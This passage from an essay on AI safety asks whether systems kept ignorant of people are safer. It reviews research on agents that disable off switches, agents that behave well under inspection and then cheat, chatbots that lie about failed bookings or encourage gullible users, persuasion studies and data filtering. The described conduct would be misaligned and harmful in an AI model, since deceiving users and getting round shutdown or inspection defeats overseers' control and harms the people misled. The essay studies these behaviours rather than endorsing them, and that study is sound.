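- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

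In both, r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. (The arithmetic below leaves out the discount.)

Suppose the cart reaches the worker's stretch of floor on its fifth step. If it carries on, it will earn another 45 points, which is 50 minus one for each of the five remaining steps. If the button holds it there, it will lose another 95. Q-learning's target for the fifth step is −1 + 45 = 44 in every run, because Q-learning computes the target from the best next action even when the button forces a different one. Sarsa's target is 44 in half the runs and −1 − 95 = −96 in the other half, or −26 on average.

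With the four earlier steps subtracted, Q-learning values the straight route at 40 and Sarsa values it at −30. Both value the detour at 34. The Q-learning cart therefore drives past the worker and does not avoid being stopped, while the Sarsa cart takes the detour.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it keeps exploring, and that Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. During an interruption, it updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one, so it learns what the straight route would be worth if nobody intervened.

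A safely interruptible cart has no reason to disable the stop button or to keep it working. If the plate that disables the button lay on the shortest route, the Q-learning cart would drive over it and disable the button by accident.

### The off-switch world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test of this theory, with the same rewards and time limit as in the cart example. An agent has to walk through a narrow warehouse corridor to reach its goal. In the background story, people often need to turn the agent off there so that it doesn't collide with other workers, but the grid contains no workers, only a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the run ends. The agent can disable the tile by pressing a button elsewhere, but this requires a longer path.

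The experimenters trained the same two algorithms as in the side-effects world, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to step on the button, while Rainbow ignored it and walked through the tile. This matches the theory, because Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning, whereas A2C, like Sarsa, learns from the rewards that follow its actual behaviour, including forced actions.

Rainbow's result depended on which move it learned from. When the tile held the agent, it replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up". *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that the experimenters had to alter the program so that Rainbow learned from "up", the move that took place. Had it learned from "left", its data would have shown that moving left in the corridor often leaves the agent in place, and Rainbow too would have treated the interruption like ice.

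The theory therefore covers only interruptions that the agent records as forced actions. If a worker stopped a Q-learning cart by wedging a pallet under its wheels, the cart would record that it chose to drive forward but didn't move, and it would learn to avoid that spot.

The theory also doesn't cover punishment. Q-learning is unaffected by forced actions, but it learns from rewards like any other learner. In another of these grid worlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a "supervisor" is present, as it is in half the runs. The supervisor is just a pattern that the agent can see on the grid. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the pattern was missing.

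### Which algorithms respond to interruption

The experimenters attributed the difference between A2C and Rainbow to the distinction between *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of the behaviour they are currently following, and *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn the value of some other behaviour. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a more accurate dividing line is whether the algorithm's estimates include the effects of being overridden. For example, a version of Sarsa that learns from the actions it would have chosen leaves the off switch alone, even though it is on-policy.

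They also tested an *evolution strategy*, which tries many variants of a policy and shifts towards those with the highest total reward. It uses only that total, so it responds to anything that lowers it, including interruptions.

The experiments included two tests besides the off-switch world. In one, the agent passes a flask of whisky. Drinking it gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. In the other, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and the task has a flaw that it can exploit for an extra point. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses three points.

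| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Supervised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | leaves it alone | drinks | tries to exploit the flaw in both versions, so the supervisor stops it |
| Sarsa, learning from its own choices | leaves it alone | drinks | same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | disables it | avoids | chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw |
| Evolution strategy | disables it | avoids | behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

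The algorithms that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore every override of their actions, including those caused by damage they do to themselves. A designer who wants a robot to protect its motors but tolerate a stop button has to tell the algorithm which changes count as interruptions.

In all 100 training runs on the supervised task, the evolution strategy passed the inspection and then cheated, which is what people fear from a scheming AI. But its policy was only a small table of probabilities for each action in each state, and nothing in the table represented a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable here, although it earns less reward, because its attempts to cheat are obvious to the supervisor.

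Combining several learners can also undo the protection. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam riding in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by following too closely. When the road turns snowy and Adam wants to slow down, he can't because Bob's car is too close.

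This could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own, because the braking changes the traffic around Bob's car but doesn't override that car's actions. In this thought experiment, Bob's car only needs to connect a short gap with a higher speed, without any representation of Adam's fear of a crash.

### Organisms that stopped copying under test

A case from digital evolution shows how far such a search can go in defeating a researcher. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments in which evolving programs surprised the people running them. One comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, a developer of Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

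Ofria wanted to study how these digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to exclude that effect. He set the system to pause after every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those numbers, so the filter recorded them as slow and let them through. Back in the main population, they received other inputs and copied themselves quickly.

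He then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that always performed a task would fail the test, but one that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of passing and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

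The organisms contained no representation of Ofria, of a test or of deletion. Each was a short program, and some halted in response to particular numbers. No organism learned from the filter, since those it caught were deleted. The filter selected for this reaction by removing every fast mutant except those that happened to look slow when measured. Drug-resistant bacteria arise in a similar way.

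The same collection describes a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its operators limited the processor time each candidate program could use, to prevent runaway computation. The system produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit.

These stories show that a blind search can defeat a check, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions, and the account of Ofria's experiment gives no figures for how many organisms escaped the filter or how long they took to evolve.

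### Learning from interruptions and foreseeing them

All these learners had many chances to find a way around the interruption. In the off-switch world, each agent trained for a million steps, or at least 10,000 attempts at 100 steps per run. The evolution strategy in the supervised task needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms. Zimmer (2005) reports in *Aliens Invade East Lansing* that Avida can run through a hundred thousand generations in a few hours.

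Such a process can't learn to avoid an interruption that hasn't happened yet. A cart that nobody has ever stopped values the straight route at 40 and the detour at 34, so it drives straight towards the worker, and the first press of the button works. If the owners then scrap the cart, it has no later run in which to use the experience. This kind of learning is therefore unlikely to defeat people who intervene once, decisively and in a new way.

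That reassurance is weaker if many copies share what they learn. If a company trains 10,000 carts on their pooled data, the carts it scraps still shape the behaviour of the ones it keeps. Routine interruptions, such as emergency stops on a production line, also provide the repetition that the process needs.

An agent that plans ahead doesn't need to be stopped repeatedly first. If its model of the warehouse includes the fact that the button cuts the motor, it can calculate, before anyone presses the button, that a press would change its score from 40 to −100. The theorem by Turner and colleagues, under which most objectives favour avoiding shutdown, also assumes an agent that can predict where its actions lead, but doesn't require that the agent has ever been stopped.

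An agent can plan ahead without resisting interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealized agent, one that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. Its designers have to make it plan as if nobody will interrupt it again, and no real computer could run it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning algorithm can be adapted so easily, mentioning methods that search directly for a good policy, such as evolution strategies.

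*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reporting that some language models have resisted shutdown when it would leave a task unfinished. These models know a great deal about people, so they can't show what a planner that knows nothing about humans would do.

Not knowing about people handicaps a planner because it has to estimate how likely an interruption is. It can know what the button does without knowing that a worker is about to press it. It might guard the button anyway, since a falling box could also press it, and in the cart example a 4% risk is enough to justify the detour. But, as with retaliation, the planner couldn't prepare for a method that people had never used, such as cutting the cables outside the building.

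## Experiments on manipulation with and without knowledge of people

A cart can disable its stop button without changing what anyone believes, but deception requires changing beliefs. The case for human-blind AI depends on the assumption that a system can't do much of this without a model of people, which is only partly true. In one of the best-known cases of a machine fooling its judges, the machine was a simulated robot hand that had no model of the people watching it.

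### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues explain the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A robot starts by moving at random. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. The robot learns by trial and error to raise the predicted score, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores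 of two clips, the predictor assumes that

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. (The researchers also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to 71%.)

Human approval puts information about people into a predictor that began with none. Each choice between two clips adds at most one bit, and one robot needed about 900 choices to learn a backflip. Those choices hold no more information than a line or two of text, but after training on them, the predictor could forecast which backflips a person would like. Strictly speaking, this makes it a human model, though a tiny one that is useless for predicting anything else people do.

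The hand's predictor learned the raters' error in the same way. The raters had trouble judging depth, so they approved of clips in which the hand was merely in line with the object, and the predictor learned to score that position highly. This could happen without the predictor or the robot representing a camera, an eye or a false belief.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. A system that understood human vision might have looked for another angle that still misled them, but the hand could have learned to use one only if it reached that angle by chance and the raters again rewarded it by mistake.

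More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because the hand's predictor was already right about what people would approve, and it was the people who misjudged what the hand was doing. More feedback does help when the predictor is wrong about people. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, so none could correct the predictor later, and a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

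### Learners that change their own users

A system that nobody rates can also steer people. Suppose a news service scores its recommendation program on how accurately it predicts which articles users will click. The program can score higher by predicting better or by changing its audience to be more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when simple learners do the latter.

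They first reduced the problem to a game with no people in it. A program chooses between two moves, "defect" and "cooperate", and its reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. The researchers wanted a program that considers only the current reward. Such a program has no reason to give up points now to change its surroundings, so it should always defect, and basic learners almost always did.

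The behaviour often changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its present reward, but copies that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, scored higher and spread. Selection therefore favoured giving up present reward for later reward, much as it had favoured the digital organisms that hid their copying speed from Ofria's filter.

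Even without this outer process, Q-learning sometimes failed the test, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last move usually earns 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so cooperating can look just as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service. Its simulated users belong to types with different interests. Seeing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who don't care for the top article become less likely to return. A very small neural network sees the user's type and chooses the top article. With population-based training, the network's predictions improved faster. Its audience also changed faster, and users' interests drifted further from where they started.

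The experiment shows that a change in the training method can increase the drift even though the score is still prediction accuracy. It can't show how much real news services change their readers, because the researchers built the drift into this world. The increase appeared only among networks that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate networks caused less drift with population-based training than without it, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at predicting its users before selection can exploit its influence on them.

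Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among several copies of the world, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news service.

### Learning whom to deceive

Chatbots start with far more knowledge of people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

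In one task, the chatbot tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This resembles the robot hand's trick, because all users lack the same information and the same lie works on all of them. A program that knew nothing about people and could report only "booked" or "failed" could presumably learn from the same ratings to report "booked" when the tool fails.

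In another task, users tell the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users reward sound advice, but a gullible minority rewards encouragement to give in. Each conversation begins with background on the user, which describes the gullible ones as dependent and easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sound advice.

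Some simplified arithmetic shows why knowledge of the individual matters here. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice, and the other 2%, the gullible users, approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gets 98% approval by giving everyone sound advice and 2% by encouraging everyone, so training favours sound advice, which protects the gullible users. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets 100% by giving each group the reply it approves of. That is a gain of only two percentage points, but it was apparently enough for training to produce this behaviour.

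Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But it is hard to keep a model ignorant about its users. The chatbot still singled out the gullible users when their gullibility wasn't stated in their background, because it could use other differences between the groups.

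The chatbot was also more flexible than the robot hand. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about success. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Both systems learned by trial and error, but the hand's random variations are movements, while the chatbot's are things one person might say to another, which already include plausible excuses.

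Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after this training, and none when only 2% of users were gullible. No real people took part, so the results show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

### Persuasion by many models

The largest body of evidence about effects on real people concerns political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much various changes to the model added to its persuasive effect.

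| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, among models with identical further training | 1.83 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a predictor of persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
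| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain was modest. The fitted trend implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.19 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion among models that commercial developers had further trained.

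The persuasion predictor works much like the one that trained the robot hand. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to forecast how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, and the predictor picked one. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A narrow model of what persuades people can make up for a large difference in size, as long as another model writes the candidate replies.

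Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried several methods, some of which gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons along with age, gender and party, but none added more than one point. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and this made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

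Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus. They gave 21 pence more than a control group after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

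The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as the accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

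### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

If volume is enough, a system may be able to persuade people without understanding the particular person it is talking to. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, where a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Two of those four would win the target over, but if the persuader reveals all four, the target will choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore benefits from knowing what the target already knows and wants. The researchers displayed this information in half the conditions, and in the others the persuader had to ask for it.

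The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The targets were a bot that responded only to relevant facts, people playing an assigned role, and people with their own opinions.

| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | displayed | 65% | 22% |
| Bot | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People in a role | displayed | 66% | 35% |
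| People in a role | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own opinions | displayed | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own opinions | hidden | 43% | 37% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot wanted, it did no better than revealing facts at random, which would succeed less than 10% of the time. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. The same approach worked half the time on people playing a role, though o3 asked about their knowledge or wishes less than once every two games.

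People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered information and could go along with the persuader when two options looked equally good to them. Much of this persuasion did them no harm, since they almost never ended up worse off than the bot would have with the same facts.

These results don't show that a human-blind system could persuade anyone, because o3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Its failure to find out about one particular mind might also reflect poor planning in general, and newer models may do better. The results for people with their own opinions are uncertain, since o3 played only 41 of those games.

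Personal information added less than half a point in the political study, but knowledge of the target made a very large difference to o3 against the bot. The most likely explanation is that such knowledge matters when people respond differently to the same message. A good set of facts about housing policy sways most readers in the same direction. In the proposal game, the facts that win over one target can put off another, and the gullible users in the chatbot experiment rewarded the replies that other users rejected. An optimizer's ignorance of individuals would protect people most in cases like these.

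### What laboratory persuasion leaves out

Every model used as a persuader in these conversation studies had learned from human writing. The researchers varied only what a model knew about one person, so the most informative comparison, between models with and without any knowledge of people, is still missing.

Most of the studies also measure persuasion, which includes giving someone good reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation more narrowly, as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but how often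 it used such techniques didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded. Results also differed by country and topic. The measure of success still counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, and researchers can't ethically do participants serious harm.

Laboratory studies also remove the persuader's hardest practical problem, getting strangers' attention, by paying people to take part. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, people can leave, ask a friend or look something up. The effects also shrank with time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months.

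Other omissions could make the laboratory results too reassuring. A real system might talk to the same person every day and gain their trust. It might also need to persuade them only once, since a safety inspector's approval of a factory can take effect even if the inspector regrets it six months later. Because the researchers told the models to persuade, these studies can't show how often a system would try to persuade people in pursuit of its own objective.

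### How much a system has to know

A system can crudely fool a fixed evaluator without any concept of people, as the robot hand did. Evidence from Williams and colleagues suggests that the same pressure to satisfy an evaluator produces simple lies wherever raters can't see what a system did. Persuading people in conversation takes broad knowledge of language and of the arguments people find convincing, but little insight into the individual.

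Flexible, targeted deception appears to require a model of people that is at least good enough to tell individuals apart and to produce a new story when the old one fails. This conclusion is less certain because it rests on the absence of counterexamples. All the systems in this section that tailored their deception to individuals were language models, and nobody has given a system without knowledge of humans the same opportunities.

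So the factory designer's ignorance of people gives more protection if its evaluators vary. Repeated checks of the same drawings can still select for hazards that the drawings don't show. But if the owners send a new inspector to walk through a full-size mock-up, a designer that knows nothing about people can't anticipate what that inspector will notice, while one that understands inspectors could prepare for the visit.

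## Tests of whether ignorance of people can be created and kept

A factory designer that can't anticipate an inspector this year may be able to next year. Its ignorance protects people only while it lasts, so it matters whether developers can create such ignorance on purpose and whether a working system would stay ignorant. The experiments below removed knowledge of subjects such as dangerous biology, medicine or the name of a city, but none removed knowledge of people.

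### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To build their filters, the researchers had another model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every training document containing at least two of those terms, 8–9% of the total.

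On the harder of two tests about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they kept their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens about the subject. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still knew less about it than an unfiltered one. Safeguards that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to retrain it.

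The ignorance is less durable than this suggests, because the retraining used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable text to be scarcer than computing power, since the collection they used, along with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

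The filtered models also did well on questions about biological threats when they were given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, but no defence held when a model was both retrained and given such a passage.

By autumn 2026, the lead author had become more pessimistic. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, writes that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download and modify, and that even aggressive filtering won't stay effective as models improve. In 2025 he had thought that a model added little by looking up dangerous facts for someone who could search for them directly. He now thinks he based that view too heavily on the chatbots of the time. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still let him get much more done.

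### Filters and larger models

Two studies from 2026 found that filters work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested whether filtering out individual tokens or whole documents could remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. With token filtering, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold loss of computing power.

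Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They scored how well each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning a perfect match in ranking. As they scaled the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral proteins in the training data and by 0.071 without them. Removing them made almost no difference to the scores for other proteins.

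The filter "works better" on larger models in that they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. But the filtered protein models still improved as they grew, gaining 36% of the usual improvement on viruses from non-viral proteins alone. People's safety depends on what a system can do rather than how far it lags behind a better-informed one. If knowledge of people follows the same pattern, a large human-blind system would know less about people than an ordinary system of its size but more than a small human-blind one.

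Restoring the lost ability also cost more as models grew, but even for the largest protein model, it took at most about $80 of computing time with access to the removed sequences.

### Working out what is missing

A system can sometimes infer what its developers left out. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on statements about five unnamed cities. One was called "City 50337", and a typical statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The statements mentioned only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. No single statement could identify City 50337, but together they implied that it was Paris.

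After about 5,000 statements per city, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. Asked to pick a city's typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a 57% probability. The researchers had never trained it on either kind of question.

The model made the inference during training and never wrote it down, so an overseer who read everything it wrote might not notice that it had identified the city until somebody asked. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in an ordinary GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed.

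Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both are far weaker than the models of 2026.

A better reason not to apply the result directly to human-blind systems comes from a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, which argued that the model must already have been able to represent the concept and that training only linked a new label to it. GPT-3.5 knew a great deal about Paris before training introduced the label City 50337 for it. A system with no concept of people would have to build one, which is harder, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could.

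However, models can learn a lot from small amounts of data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French although its training documents were in English, because a few of them contained short French phrases. Models can also infer missing information by reasoning. Under O'Brien's post about *Deep Ignorance*, a commenter pointed out that a model that had never read about bombs might still design "a compact device" that releases a lot of energy in under a second. Preventing this with certainty would require removing the model's knowledge of physics or its ability to reason, which would make it useless for physics.

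The same could happen with people. Suppose a factory designer knows that soft obstacles move around the floor, that forklifts sometimes approach them, and that the line tends to halt just before a collision. A good enough reasoner could infer that something is protecting the soft obstacles, and perhaps that they are protecting one another.

### Why people are harder to leave out than viruses

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as how to modify a particular virus. It seems to work less well for broad tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. A general understanding of people looks much more like a broad tendency than a precise fact. A blocklist for biological threats can use technical terms, but one for people would have to include common words like "want", "said"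 and "you". Even with those words deleted, the text would still carry information about people, because someone wrote it for a reader to follow.

Material that isn't prose contains traces of people as well:

- *Code* has variable names such as "customer_age", error messages that tell somebody what to do next, and comments that explain a shortcut to a colleague.
- *Units* reflect bodies and habits. The foot is roughly the length of one, and counting in tens probably comes from having ten fingers.
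- *Tools* fit their users' bodies, like the handrails in the factory designer's catalogue.
- *Prices* contain some psychology. If many end in 99, buyers probably pay most attention to the first digits.
- *The choice of problems* shows what somebody cares about. A request for a drug that kills one type of cell and spares the rest suggests that somebody is made of the rest.

Even protein data may carry such traces. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, dominated the proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the unfiltered models predicted this family best. This is probably because biologists have studied HIV so intensively. A system that detected the imbalance would have a clue that whoever collected the data was especially interested in one kind of virus.

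A system can infer more about people from some of these clues than from others. It could learn something about human bodies from the height of a handrail, but nothing about what an inspector will believe. Nobody has measured how many clues a system needs before it can predict people well enough to deceive them.

It may be more practical to keep a system ignorant only of its reviewers, which is all the audit argument needs. Checklists, test procedures and descriptions of monitoring systems are specific and appear in relatively few documents, so a filter might remove them. The discussion under O'Brien's post includes a plan to train models without text on how developers test and control AI. But a model that understands people in general could probably guess much of what a reviewer would check.

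### How the strongest science systems learned

Some scientific programs learn almost nothing about people because their training data contains almost nothing about them. AlphaGo Zero was trained only on Go positions, and Maiwald and colleagues' models were trained only on protein sequences, so neither kind of program needed a filter for human psychology. Both kinds are also too narrow to plan a factory, for example.

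The major mathematical results of 2026 came from a different kind of system. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026), an internal version of OpenAI's next major model solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Earlier in the year, another OpenAI model made a breakthrough on the question of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Martin Cid Magazine describes that model as a general-purpose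 one from the family that handles chat and customer service.

Anthropic has published few details of how it trains its models, as *Behold Mythos!* notes in an article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's system card for the pair lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training data. For Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic (2026) states that its web crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Training data of this kind includes an enormous amount of information about people, even if the models are later used to prove results about prime numbers.

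This shows which route the companies took but doesn't rule out others. Mathematics might be the best place to try another. A program can check a formal proof as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner, so a system could in principle learn from the checker alone. It would have to discover for itself methods that existing models can learn from centuries of human work, and that would probably cost far more. Someone would also have to tell it which theorems are worth proving. Engineering is harder, because no program can check whether a new alloy will crack after ten years, and the measurements come from laboratories that people built and run.

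Anyone who wants a human-blind system with the abilities of the 2026 models therefore cannot train it the way those models were trained. Giving up that training may be acceptable for a single narrow task. At a British parliamentary hearing in October 2026, quoted in the discussion under O'Brien's post, Sarah Edwards MP asked why developers need to train models on everything in the world if the public sector will use them for specific jobs.

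### Proposals and a partial trial

Some proposals restrict what a system sees from the start. Hubinger's STEM AI, for example, would learn only from abstract technical problems. The researcher known as davidad has suggested an especially strict rule, under which developers would use only training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI and atoms followed different laws. Much of pure mathematics would pass, and so would Go positions if the octopuses happened to play Go. A catalogue of factory machines would fail, as would nearly everything a system needs to design a better computer chip, because the design has to suit existing factories.

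The closest trial so far filtered out text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that do. They trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* after removing about 9% of the documents, mostly discussion of AI. They also trained a model on unfiltered text plus millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. In each test question, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

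| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added, nothing filtered out | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good behaviour helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. This is some evidence against relying on ignorance, at least for language models, but it is limited because the models only picked answers on a test and didn't act. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%, and the unfiltered model's 45% may be partly guesswork.

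### Staying ignorant in an inhabited world

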